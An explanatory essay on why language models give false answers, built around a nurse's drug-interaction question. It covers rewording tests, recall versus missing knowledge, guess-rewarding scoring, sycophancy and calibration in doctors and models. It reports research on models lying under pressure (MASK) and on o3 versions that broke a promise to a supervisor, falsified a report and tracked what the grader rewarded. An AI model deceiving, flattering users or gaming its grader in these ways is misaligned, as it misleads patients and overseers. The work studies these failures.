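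Suppose a model states without hedging that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, and an investigator rewords the question in ten ways. "What does sotorasib act on?" would be a fair rewording, but "Which form of KRAS does sotorasib act on?" would not, because it gives away part of the answer. How the error is labelled depends on the model's ten new answers.

| Responses to the ten rewordings | Label |
|---|---|
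| Nine wrong, one correct | SI |
| Ten wrong | CF |
| Nine wrong, one "I don't know" | UNK |
| Eight wrong, one "I don't know", one correct | SI |

The UNK label can be misleading. In the third row, the original question got a confident false answer. Kim and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt when someone asked differently, but that makes no difference to a nurse who has already read the first answer.

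An eleventh rewording could change a CF label to SI if it produced the correct answer, but no further testing could change SI back to CF. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of CF labels as an upper limit on how often the model cannot produce the correct answer.

### How stable are the labels?

Kim and colleagues wrote up to 30 rewordings of each question and checked how many they needed. Labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with labels based on all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). The labels were also more stable than the answers. Across conditions, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

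This kappa is far higher than the near-zero one that Zwaan and colleagues found when physicians tried to name cognitive biases, but the two measure different things. Zwaan's measures agreement between people, while Kim's measures agreement between a procedure that uses ten rewordings and the same procedure with 30. Some agreement was inevitable in Kim's case because the ten rewordings were taken from the 30. The result shows that an investigator can stop at about ten rewordings, but not that two engineers would agree on what caused an error.

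A closer equivalent to Zwaan's study would have two teams write their own rewordings for the same errors, grade the responses separately and compare labels. The teams would probably agree more often than the physicians did, because they would apply a fixed rule to answers they could observe. They could still disagree about whether a rewording contained a hint or whether a vague answer was correct.

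### What the labels predicted

If the labels reflect different causes, SI errors should respond to simple changes in how the model produces its answer, while CF errors should need new information. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using short factual questions and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They labelled the errors with and without an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

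Without that invitation, uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the SI errors they flagged and 3.9% of the CF errors. With it, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%. The CF label was therefore a good predictor that these methods would fail.

The low success rate on SI is not very surprising, because rewording a typical SI question rarely produced the correct answer. Gemma gave it for about 17% of the rewordings (roughly five out of 30) and Llama for about 13% (roughly four). A system that reworded such a question and took the most common answer could still get it wrong. An investigator can pick out the correct response using an answer key, which a nurse wouldn't have.

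Methods that brought in external knowledge corrected about 20% of the CF errors they flagged, while most other methods corrected close to none. This supports the prediction that CF errors need new information, although most of the flagged errors remained even when it was added. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information may not have included the missing fact. For example, a search might return a page about the wrong drug, which wouldn't help the nurse.

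External knowledge can also bring a new source of error. Ganesh and colleagues gave models access to Wikipedia passages through a search tool. The models made fewer errors overall, but their answers to some questions they had always got wrong now varied with the wording, because the search tool returned different documents for different phrasings. In Kim's terms, some of these questions may have moved from CF to SI.

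The invitation to admit doubt had the largest effect on the labels.

| Share of errors | CF | SI | UNK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the invitation | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| With the invitation | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

One added instruction turned most of the CF errors into UNK, without retraining the model or giving it new facts. For a question about drug safety, that could be valuable, because a nurse who reads "I don't know" can call a pharmacist. But the UNK label requires only one admission of doubt across all the test conditions, so the table does not show how often a user would see one. A hospital considering the instruction would have to measure that itself, and also count any correct answers that the instruction turned into "I don't know".

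The invitation also left a group of CF errors that were harder to detect, on which the model never admitted doubt even when told it could. Uncertainty-based detectors missed 50.4% of these, compared with 35.9% of SI errors, although the results varied widely between methods. Without the invitation, the detectors missed CF and SI errors at similar rates, 34.2% and 35.6%. With or without the invitation, they gave their highest average hallucination scores to UNK, the one group in which the model had already shown doubt.

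### How often researchers make these distinctions

Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% defined it as any factual error, 21% as text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicted itself. A method that reduces hallucination in one paper may therefore have no effect on the errors counted in another.

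Some of the papers also recommended giving the model new information without checking whether it needed any. The researchers looked for this in 31 papers that defined hallucinations in terms of factual errors and discussed uncertainty. Fourteen concluded that external knowledge or retraining was necessary, but about ten of those had never tested whether the errors persisted after rewording. A doctor who prescribes a drug without testing for the disease takes a similar risk, since the drug may work but may also be unnecessary.

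The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them the new scheme. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did. When asked which distinctions mattered most, 19 chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose where the error originates. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers see important differences between errors even though they usually report a single error rate.

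### Is the result circular?

One objection is that Kim and colleagues define CF as an error that survives every rewording, so methods based on rewording would seem bound to fail on it. They reply that the methods were given only the original prompt, not the rewordings or the labels. The gap between SI and CF also appeared with methods that don't use rewording, such as those that change how the model picks tokens.

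This answers the simplest version of the objection, but SI and CF could still be the easier and harder ends of a single scale of how hard errors are to correct. A model that answers five out of 30 rewordings correctly is closer to being right than one that never does, so almost any change is more likely to correct it. A fix that worked better on CF than on SI would be the strongest evidence that the two have different causes, but Kim and colleagues did not find one. Even the methods that added external knowledge corrected SI more often than CF.

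The detection results are more encouraging. Methods that use the model's internal activations detected CF better than SI, while methods that rely on doubt expressed in the text did worst on CF. That reversal is hard to explain if the categories differ only in how difficult they are to detect. However, each group contained only a few methods, which also differed in other ways.

In the trial of Brazilian trainees by Mamede and colleagues, each kind of training helped only with the diseases it covered. Kim's results match fixes to categories less neatly. Methods that took account of wording worked well on SI but barely helped with CF, while external knowledge helped with both. An engineer could use a CF label to rule out the wording methods, which take less effort, but an SI label would not rule out external knowledge, which takes more.

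### Lucky guesses and different thresholds

One correct response is enough for an SI label, so an investigator using the rewording test can mistake a lucky guess for knowledge. The nurse's question has only two answers, safe or unsafe. If a model has no information about the two drugs and guesses at random each time, the chance that it gets all ten rewordings wrong is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The investigator would almost certainly label the error SI and conclude that the model had the fact.

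Kim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking for names, dates and other short answers that are hard to guess. An investigator could adapt the test for the nurse's question by asking which interaction the two drugs have, or by requiring far more correct responses than guessing would produce.

HACK has a much stricter threshold, requiring six correct answers out of six. If a model answered correctly once in six tries, Simhi and colleagues would leave the question out of their analysis, while Kim and colleagues would count the knowledge as accessible. The two schemes' figures for "errors despite knowledge" are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

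A CF label also covers two situations that may need different fixes. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored the fact in a form that none of the tested wordings could retrieve. New training text might help with the first, while better use of stored knowledge might help with the second.

### Do the distinctions hold for larger models?

Simhi and Kim tested small models on short factual questions, but larger models store far more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested a related distinction on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the time. They distinguished facts a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts it stored but cannot retrieve ("lost keys").

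The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They then tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. A fact counted as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

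GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Most of their errors on Wikipedia facts were failures of recall.

The distinction also predicted what would help. When the models generated intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This gap is larger than the one steering produced in HACK, and the models were much stronger.

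In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% in the smallest version to 23% in the largest, but failures of recall became more common. Part of that rise was unavoidable, because a model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored. Still, the results suggest that increasing a model's size mainly fixes missing knowledge, while thinking mainly fixes recall. Calderon and colleagues did not test whether searching for information or adding training text would work better on the facts a model lacked.

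In 104 statistical comparisons, they found no significant difference in overall performance between questions worded like the original passage and questions worded more naturally. Although this seems to count against the rewording test, it leaves open how often rewording would correct individual errors in models like GPT-5, because overall performance can stay the same while answers to individual questions change, as they did in the study by Ganesh and colleagues. The direction of the question did matter, with GPT-5 directly recalling 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse.

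Wikipedia is also a favourable test, because developers are likely to include it in training. A hospital's own dosing protocol may never have been in the training text, and a drug interaction discovered last month would not have been. Rewording the question or thinking for longer would not help a model recall facts missing from its training, so the assistant would need to look them up. None of these tests cover other causes, such as training that rewards guessing, a tendency to agree with the user or a broken search tool, because the researchers asked neutral questions and compared the answers with known facts.

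## Which causes lie outside the facts a model has learned?

A model can state something false for reasons unrelated to the facts it has learned. Its training may have rewarded guesses, or the user may have hinted at the answer they hoped for. Some other goal may have outweighed accuracy, or the software around the model may have given it the wrong page. In each case the nurse would read the same false statement that the two drugs are safe together. Adding facts to the model would not remove any of these causes.

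### Scoring that rewards guesses

Students who don't know an answer often guess, because a blank earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models guess for the same reason. Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and declining earns 0, so guessing scores better however small p is. A model with no information about the nurse's two drugs would average half a point by picking "safe" or "unsafe" at random.

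Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which the tester wants the model to answer. The average score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, but *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct value.

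| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both rules, so with the penalty a model should decline in the first two rows and answer in the last.

Scoring can shape a model indirectly, through developers' choices, or more directly, through reinforcement learning. Developers choose training methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false statements. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program) scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) found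 that a model soon almost stopped admitting doubt when doing so earned the same negative reward as a wrong answer, but kept admitting it when doing so earned a neutral reward instead.

The clearest evidence that guessing is separate from knowledge comes from tests of two small OpenAI models, since superseded. Kalai and colleagues asked them 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then telling them to make their best guess because errors would not be penalised.

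| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt does not mention scoring, o4-mini would rank first on an accuracy leaderboard, although it made nearly four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess raised its error rate from 20.8% to 76.7% without changing the facts it had stored.

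This suggests that changing how the question is asked could help identify the cause. If the nurse's assistant was guessing, it should admit doubt when the prompt permits "I don't know" or states a penalty for errors. If it had failed to recall a stored fact, rewording the question or allowing time to reason should sometimes produce the right answer. Kim's invitation to admit doubt mostly produced admissions of doubt rather than right answers.

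### Changing the reward

Changing the scoring is the obvious fix, but stating the new rule in the prompt only partly works. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time and found that all four declined more often as the stated penalty rose. With a penalty of 1 point, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A nurse won't specify one, but a hospital could put one in the assistant's standing instructions.

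Building the penalty into training is harder than it looks from the formula. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with this penalty, varying the threshold t at random and stating it in each prompt. The stated threshold had little effect on the model's responses, and the model declined too often even when errors carried no penalty. *KARL* (2026) describes a worse outcome under a fixed penalty. Early in training, when the model rarely finds a right answer, declining usually scores best, so the model can learn to decline everything and never recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai's proposal.

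Wu and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to give a confidence p with each answer. The reward was 1 − (p − 1)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. The average reward is highest when p equals the model's true chance of being right. Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. After training on mathematics problems, the model's calibration error on general factual questions was about as low as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered far more of the questions correctly. Training had improved the model's confidence estimates without giving it the factual knowledge of those two models.

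*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model for only one trade-off between answering and declining, and proposes a method that lets the user set the confidence target. A hospital might set a target of 99% for drug interactions and a much lower one for a draft rota.

These fixes also reduce the number of right answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the reward for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the model then declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one factual test. It would otherwise have got most of these wrong, but its accuracy still fell, by less than 15% of its earlier level.

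### Learning what the grader rewards

A better reward doesn't guarantee that a model learns what the developer intended. The model may instead learn to produce whatever it predicts the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards honest answers, that model behaves the same as an honest one.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

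Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, although the coding task was hard to finish without it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The experiment used unreleased versions of a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and tested promises and reports, not questions about drugs. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but not that the tendency causes many false answers in products.

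Guessing is harder to fix in a model trained to track its grader, because the model could express doubt when a question looks like a test and guess when a nurse asks. An investigator would therefore need to compare its answers in settings that differ only in how they appear to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training examples may not remove the tendency, because a model that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward on those too.

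### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on such ratings can therefore favour confident answers that agree with the user, whether or not they are true.

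Suppose the nurse writes, "I'm fairly sure these two are fine together. Can he have both?" and the assistant agrees. An investigator could ask the question in three versions: one neutral, one in which the nurse expects the drugs to be safe, and one in which the nurse expects an interaction. If the assistant reliably gives the correct warning in the neutral version but follows the nurse's opinion in the other two, sycophancy is the likely cause. The neutral version is needed because a model that has learned nothing about the drugs may also follow the nurse, for lack of other information.

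The investigator should vary only the opinion, without adding evidence. "The pharmacist checked and found no interaction" adds evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response may be reasoning well. In the medical questions with planted cues described earlier, simply asserting an answer swayed models more than fabricated evidence did, which is hard to explain as sound reasoning.

Højmark and colleagues showed that researchers can also identify whom a model has learned to please. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, then used invented documents to make these parties' preferences conflict. On short programming tasks, each copy followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to favour. For example, the copy trained to favour the grader used one coding style 81 percentage points more often when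 the documents said the grader preferred it than when they said users did. The copy trained to favour users was less consistent, leaning slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. These choices were matters of style, so the experiment doesn't measure how often sycophancy leads to factual errors.

A developer would fix this by changing which answers get a good rating, for example by checking them against a reference when the rater holds a mistaken view. A hospital can't retrain the model, but its software could remove the nurse's opinion from the question, or ask the question with and without it and flag any difference between the answers. Looking up the interaction may not be enough, because a model that gives the correct warning when asked neutrally already has the information.

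### Stating what the model otherwise treats as false

A model may also contradict the answer it gives in neutral conditions because the situation favours a falsehood. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a claim that has a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a misleading press statement.

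In their test, Ren and colleagues first record what the model states under pressure, then ask about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. They treat a consistent neutral answer as the model's "belief" and count a lie when the statement under pressure contradicts it. They do not count evasive answers as lies, or cases where the neutral answers disagree. A model that is consistently mistaken about the poverty rate and repeats its mistake under pressure counts as inaccurate but not dishonest.

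Among ten prominent models from early 2025, all since superseded, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If ignorance caused these falsehoods, the more knowledgeable models should have produced fewer of them.

### Why intent is hard to establish

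Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Their test measures the contradiction, but they acknowledge that they built the intent into the prompts and did not check for it in each response.

An answer that contradicts what a model has learned isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive. In HACK, Simhi and colleagues made models get learned facts wrong with prompt changes such as typos, which gave the models no reason to deceive anyone. They still call these answers "dishonest", a term from an earlier taxonomy that means only that an answer doesn't match what the model has stored. Models lied under pressure in MASK far more often than they got learned facts wrong in HACK. This suggests that the pressure mattered, but the studies used different models and questions.

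Some pressure prompts also ask the model to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests an automated detector of deception, gives the example of a draft crediting George Washington Carver with inventing peanut butter. The detector treated continuing the draft as asserting the claim, whereas MASK's judge classified the model as not having committed to it. Such disagreements accounted for 11 of the detector's 13 false alarms in that category. On another benchmark, DeceptionBench, showing the detector the model's deceptive goal raised its score from 0.926 to 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the true answer then raised the score by only 0.003. A reviewer deciding whether a statement was a lie may therefore need to know the model's goal more than whether the statement was true.

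MASK can also miss lies. It checks only one claim per example, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found that models often lied about something else in the same response. An automated judge that read the full exchange frequently found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. Later benchmarks cover more kinds of deception. Liar's Bench, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes it, includes misleading omissions and the use of true but irrelevant statements to evade, neither of which MASK counts.

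A useful check is to remove the pressure and ask the model again. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true, its answer matched their label in 83.6% of cases. A model's written reasoning sometimes gives stronger evidence. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, the late version of o3 described its plan to promise not to use the forbidden tool and then use it as "explicit deception". But a model can also act on a goal without mentioning it in its reasoning.

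### Why knowledge is the wrong remedy

Suppose a vendor's instructions require the assistant to promote one of the nurse's two drugs, and it calls the combination safe whatever opinion the nurse expresses. Without those instructions, it gives the correct warning. The assistant is following its instructions rather than changing its answer to suit the nurse, as a sycophantic assistant would. A better drug database would not help if the assistant already has the correct answer. The hospital needs the vendor to remove the instruction, and the developer needs to train the model to refuse such instructions.

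This resembles the "violations" in Zwaan's interviews with Dutch doctors. A lecture on when to order a test would not have helped a doctor who already knew the patient needed it.

Ren and colleagues tested two direct remedies that gave the models no new facts, and both helped only somewhat. Adding an instruction to be honest improved the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal activations towards those produced by honest prompts improved the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach of changing activations.

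### Faults around the model

The assistant's answer also depends on the search tools, databases and software around the model, and on the working conditions of the person who reads it. Medical researchers would class most faults in these as system causes, and several closely resemble errors described earlier.

| Fault | How it could mislead the nurse | Similar fault in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Stale or failed retrieval | The search returns an old page, or one for a different drug | Staff mislabelled two patients' blood samples, which swapped their results |
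| Broken tool | The interaction checker fails and the model answers without it | A change of computer system left doctors without a biopsy report |
| Truncated context | The software shortens the medication list and drops a drug | A doctor did not know that staff had taken a sputum sample after antibiotics began |
| Interface that removes caveats | The model advises asking a pharmacist, but the screen shows only the first line | A letter with a correct diagnosis never reaches the patient |
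| No time to check | The nurse has other patients waiting and acts on the answer | A doctor with a heavy patient load blamed haemorrhoids for bleeding caused by cancer |

In the fourth fault, the model's text contained a caveat, but the nurse saw a confident false answer without it. Showing the nurse the full answer would help, whereas changing the model would not. The fifth fault doesn't make the answer false, but it removes the last chance to catch the error. Adding "always verify" to the screen is a weak fix if the ward's staffing leaves no time to check.

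An investigator can find the fault by comparing records of what the search returned, what entered the prompt, what the model wrote and what the screen displayed. If the correct page was in the database but the search returned another one, retrieval failed. Rerunning the question with the correct page shows whether fixing retrieval would have helped. But a correct answer on the rerun does not by itself prove that retrieval was at fault, because the page would also help a model that had never learned the interaction, so the investigator still needs the record of the failed search.

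A system fault often leads to a false answer only because the model does not report it. An assistant whose search failed could say that it found nothing, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they should not have been able to answer reliably. A quarter of the questions came with a document that lacked the value needed to answer them. The models were nearly perfect at finding information that a document did contain, yet their overall scores for admitting ignorance and stating confidence accurately ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 out of 1. That score also covers invented names, recent events and obscure facts, so it does not measure performance on incomplete documents alone. The results still show that a model that reads documents well will not necessarily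 report missing information.

Training can reduce this second failure without repairing the search. *CalibraRL* (2026) rewarded models that answer from retrieved documents for stating their confidence accurately and for declining when the evidence was poor. Calibration error fell by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. A hospital whose search tool returns the wrong pages would still need to fix it, because a nurse who gets a correct refusal still doesn't know whether the drugs interact.

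### Are training incentives a cognitive or a system cause?

A reward for guessing could belong in either Graber's system group or his cognitive group. It resembles a system cause because the developer chooses the reward, and a cognitive cause because the reward's effect is already part of the model when a nurse uses the assistant.

The argument for calling the tendency to guess cognitive is that it stays with the model in every setting. A model that has learned to guess can do so on any ward, whereas a doctor who rushes because the waiting room is full may be careful on a quiet day. The model is more like a doctor whose exams rewarded bluffing. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison with students, but note that people learn the value of admitting doubt outside school, while developers mainly evaluate models with exam-like tests.

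There is a stronger case for calling the reward for guessing a system cause, because a lasting fix requires changing the developer's process. If a developer corrects one model but keeps the same reward, the next model is likely to guess too. Part of the cause lies outside the developer's organisation, since other groups run many of the benchmarks on which developers compete. These benchmarks would count as an outside influence in Yen's framework.

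Hospitals still have some control, as GPT-5-mini's response to a single instruction shows. An investigator should therefore record both how the error arose and who can change the conditions that encouraged it. In this case the model guessed, and the developer can change the reward while the hospital can change its instructions. If the hospital records only "model error", it may ask for a model that has learned more facts, which could guess just as readily about the drugs it hasn't learned about.

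## How well does confidence track accuracy in doctors and in models?

The nurse would have been more likely to call a pharmacist if the assistant's false answer about the two drugs had sounded doubtful, whatever caused the error. But tone can only help her decide which answers to check if the assistant tends to sound less sure when it is wrong. Psychologists have long studied the relationship between confidence and accuracy in doctors, and researchers now apply many of the same measures to models.

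### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated doctor who is 80% sure of each of 100 diagnoses gets about 80 of them right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a respondent can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, someone who is 100% sure of every right answer and 99% sure of every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

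Suppose two doctors each make ten diagnoses and get six right. Doctor A is 80% confident in all ten. Doctor B is 90% confident in the six correct diagnoses and 65% confident in the four wrong ones. Both average 80% confidence and 60% accuracy, so they are equally overconfident. But a colleague who reviewed every diagnosis made with less than 80% confidence would catch all four of Doctor B's errors and none of Doctor A's.

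| Measure | How to calculate it | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Mean confidence minus mean accuracy | 20 points | 20 points |
| Expected calibration error | Group answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | Average the squared difference between confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 0.28 | 0.175 |
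| Confidence gap | Mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong | 0 points | 25 points |
| AUROC2 | Chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half | 0.5 | 1 |

For the first three measures, a score closer to zero is better. Doctor B scores worse on expected calibration error because B was 65% confident in a group of diagnoses that were all wrong, even though B's confidence is far more useful to a colleague. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so B does better on it. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) argues that the Brier score and expected calibration error also depend on how much the respondent knows, which makes it hard to compare a strong model with a weak one.

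Another measure, the ratio meta-d′/d′, is meant to remove the effect of ability. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, such as urgent and non-urgent, regardless of which answer they tend to favour. Meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means their confidence reflects all the information behind their decisions, and a ratio of 0 means it reflects none. The ratio works for questions with two possible answers but is not well defined for open questions, such as which protein a drug targets.

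Poor discrimination is harder to correct from outside than consistent overconfidence. If a hospital knows that a doctor or model is usually 20 points too confident, it can subtract 20 points from their stated confidence. It can't make a similar correction when confidence contains no information about which diagnoses are wrong.

### Early studies of doctors

In 2005, Charles Friedman and colleagues gave difficult written cases to senior medical students, doctors in training and experienced internists. The cases often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), the experienced internists diagnosed half of the cases correctly, and their confidence matched their accuracy in 64% of cases. They were underconfident (right but unsure) in about 23% of cases and overconfident (wrong but sure) in about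 13%. The students' confidence matched their accuracy more often, in 78% of cases, because they realised that the cases were too hard for them.

Friedman's team measured confidence indirectly, by asking doctors to rate how likely they were to seek further help on a four-point scale. The team treated a higher likelihood as a sign of greater doubt. But a careful doctor might want a biopsy even for a diagnosis they firmly believe, so this measure could make doctors look less confident than they were.

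Meyer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2013. They asked 118 American internists to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 as they received the history, examination findings and test results. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If we read those ratings as percentages, the internists were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. In *Bridging the gap between uncertainty, confidence and diagnostic accuracy* (2019), Zwaan and Hautz contrast the two studies and call for more research into when doctors are overconfident.

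The choice of cases explains part of Meyer's result. Almost everyone got the two harder cases wrong, so even a doctor who rated their confidence at 2 out of 10 would count as overconfident. The study is good evidence that doctors often fail to recognise when a case is misleading, but weaker evidence of how overconfident they are in ordinary practice, which contains many easier cases. Comparing the averages also doesn't show whether individual doctors were more confident when they were right.

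### Separating overconfidence from discrimination

*Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making* (Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid these problems by using many more cases and measuring discrimination as well as overconfidence. The study recruited 52 general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists in France. Each read 60 descriptions of patients with headaches and decided whether the patient needed investigation within 24 hours. Half of the descriptions contained at least one warning sign, such as fever or a stiff neck. The confidence scale ran from 50% to 100%, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

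The doctors were right in 78.6% of cases and had an average confidence of 87.5%. Of the 52 doctors, 46 were overconfident. But they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

| Patient | Doctor's decision | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent (right) | 89.0% |
| Not urgent | Not urgent (right) | 87.7% |
| Urgent | Not urgent (wrong) | 84.2% |
| Not urgent | Urgent (wrong) | 81.7% |

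The ratio meta-d′/d′ was 0.598, which means, roughly, that the doctors' confidence reflected about 60% of the information behind their decisions.

These results temper Meyer's conclusion. Doctors were overconfident by about 9 points across 60 cases that they could mostly solve, compared with 58 points on Meyer's two hard cases, which hardly anyone could solve. The doctors in the 60-case set also had some sense of when they were wrong, which Meyer's averages could not show.

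One result still supports Meyer. The doctors did worst on patients with a single warning sign (a median of 57.7% decided correctly, compared with 87.5% for patients with two or more), but their confidence did not vary measurably with the number of signs. They were also slightly more confident when they missed an urgent case than when they raised a false alarm, although a missed case is usually more dangerous.

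The doctors' discrimination was also too weak to be much use in practice. The typical doctor was only 4 percentage points more confident when right than when wrong, which a colleague would probably not notice in conversation. Lakhlifi and colleagues suggest that the doctors had little room on the scale to show a larger difference because their accuracy and confidence were already high. The doctors also had unlimited time and chose between two options, which is easier than diagnosing a patient on a ward.

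At the end of the study, the doctors estimated how many of the 60 cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that the doctors underestimated their accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, but the preprint also gives a median estimate of 83.3%, which is higher than the doctors' median accuracy of 78.3%. These figures conflict, so the result needs checking. If the doctors did underestimate their accuracy, this would mean that doctors can accept that they make mistakes without recognising them case by case.

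Other research is just as mixed. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung's *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* reviewed 77 studies, of which only 33 analysed calibration. Some found overconfidence and others underconfidence, and more experienced clinicians were not consistently better calibrated. Most of the 77 studies used written cases. In one that compared methods, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so results from written cases may not carry over to the ward.

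### Does feedback improve calibration?

Doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right, particularly in emergency departments, where patients move to another ward or go home. Randomised experiments only partly support the idea that telling doctors whether they were right helps them learn when to trust themselves.

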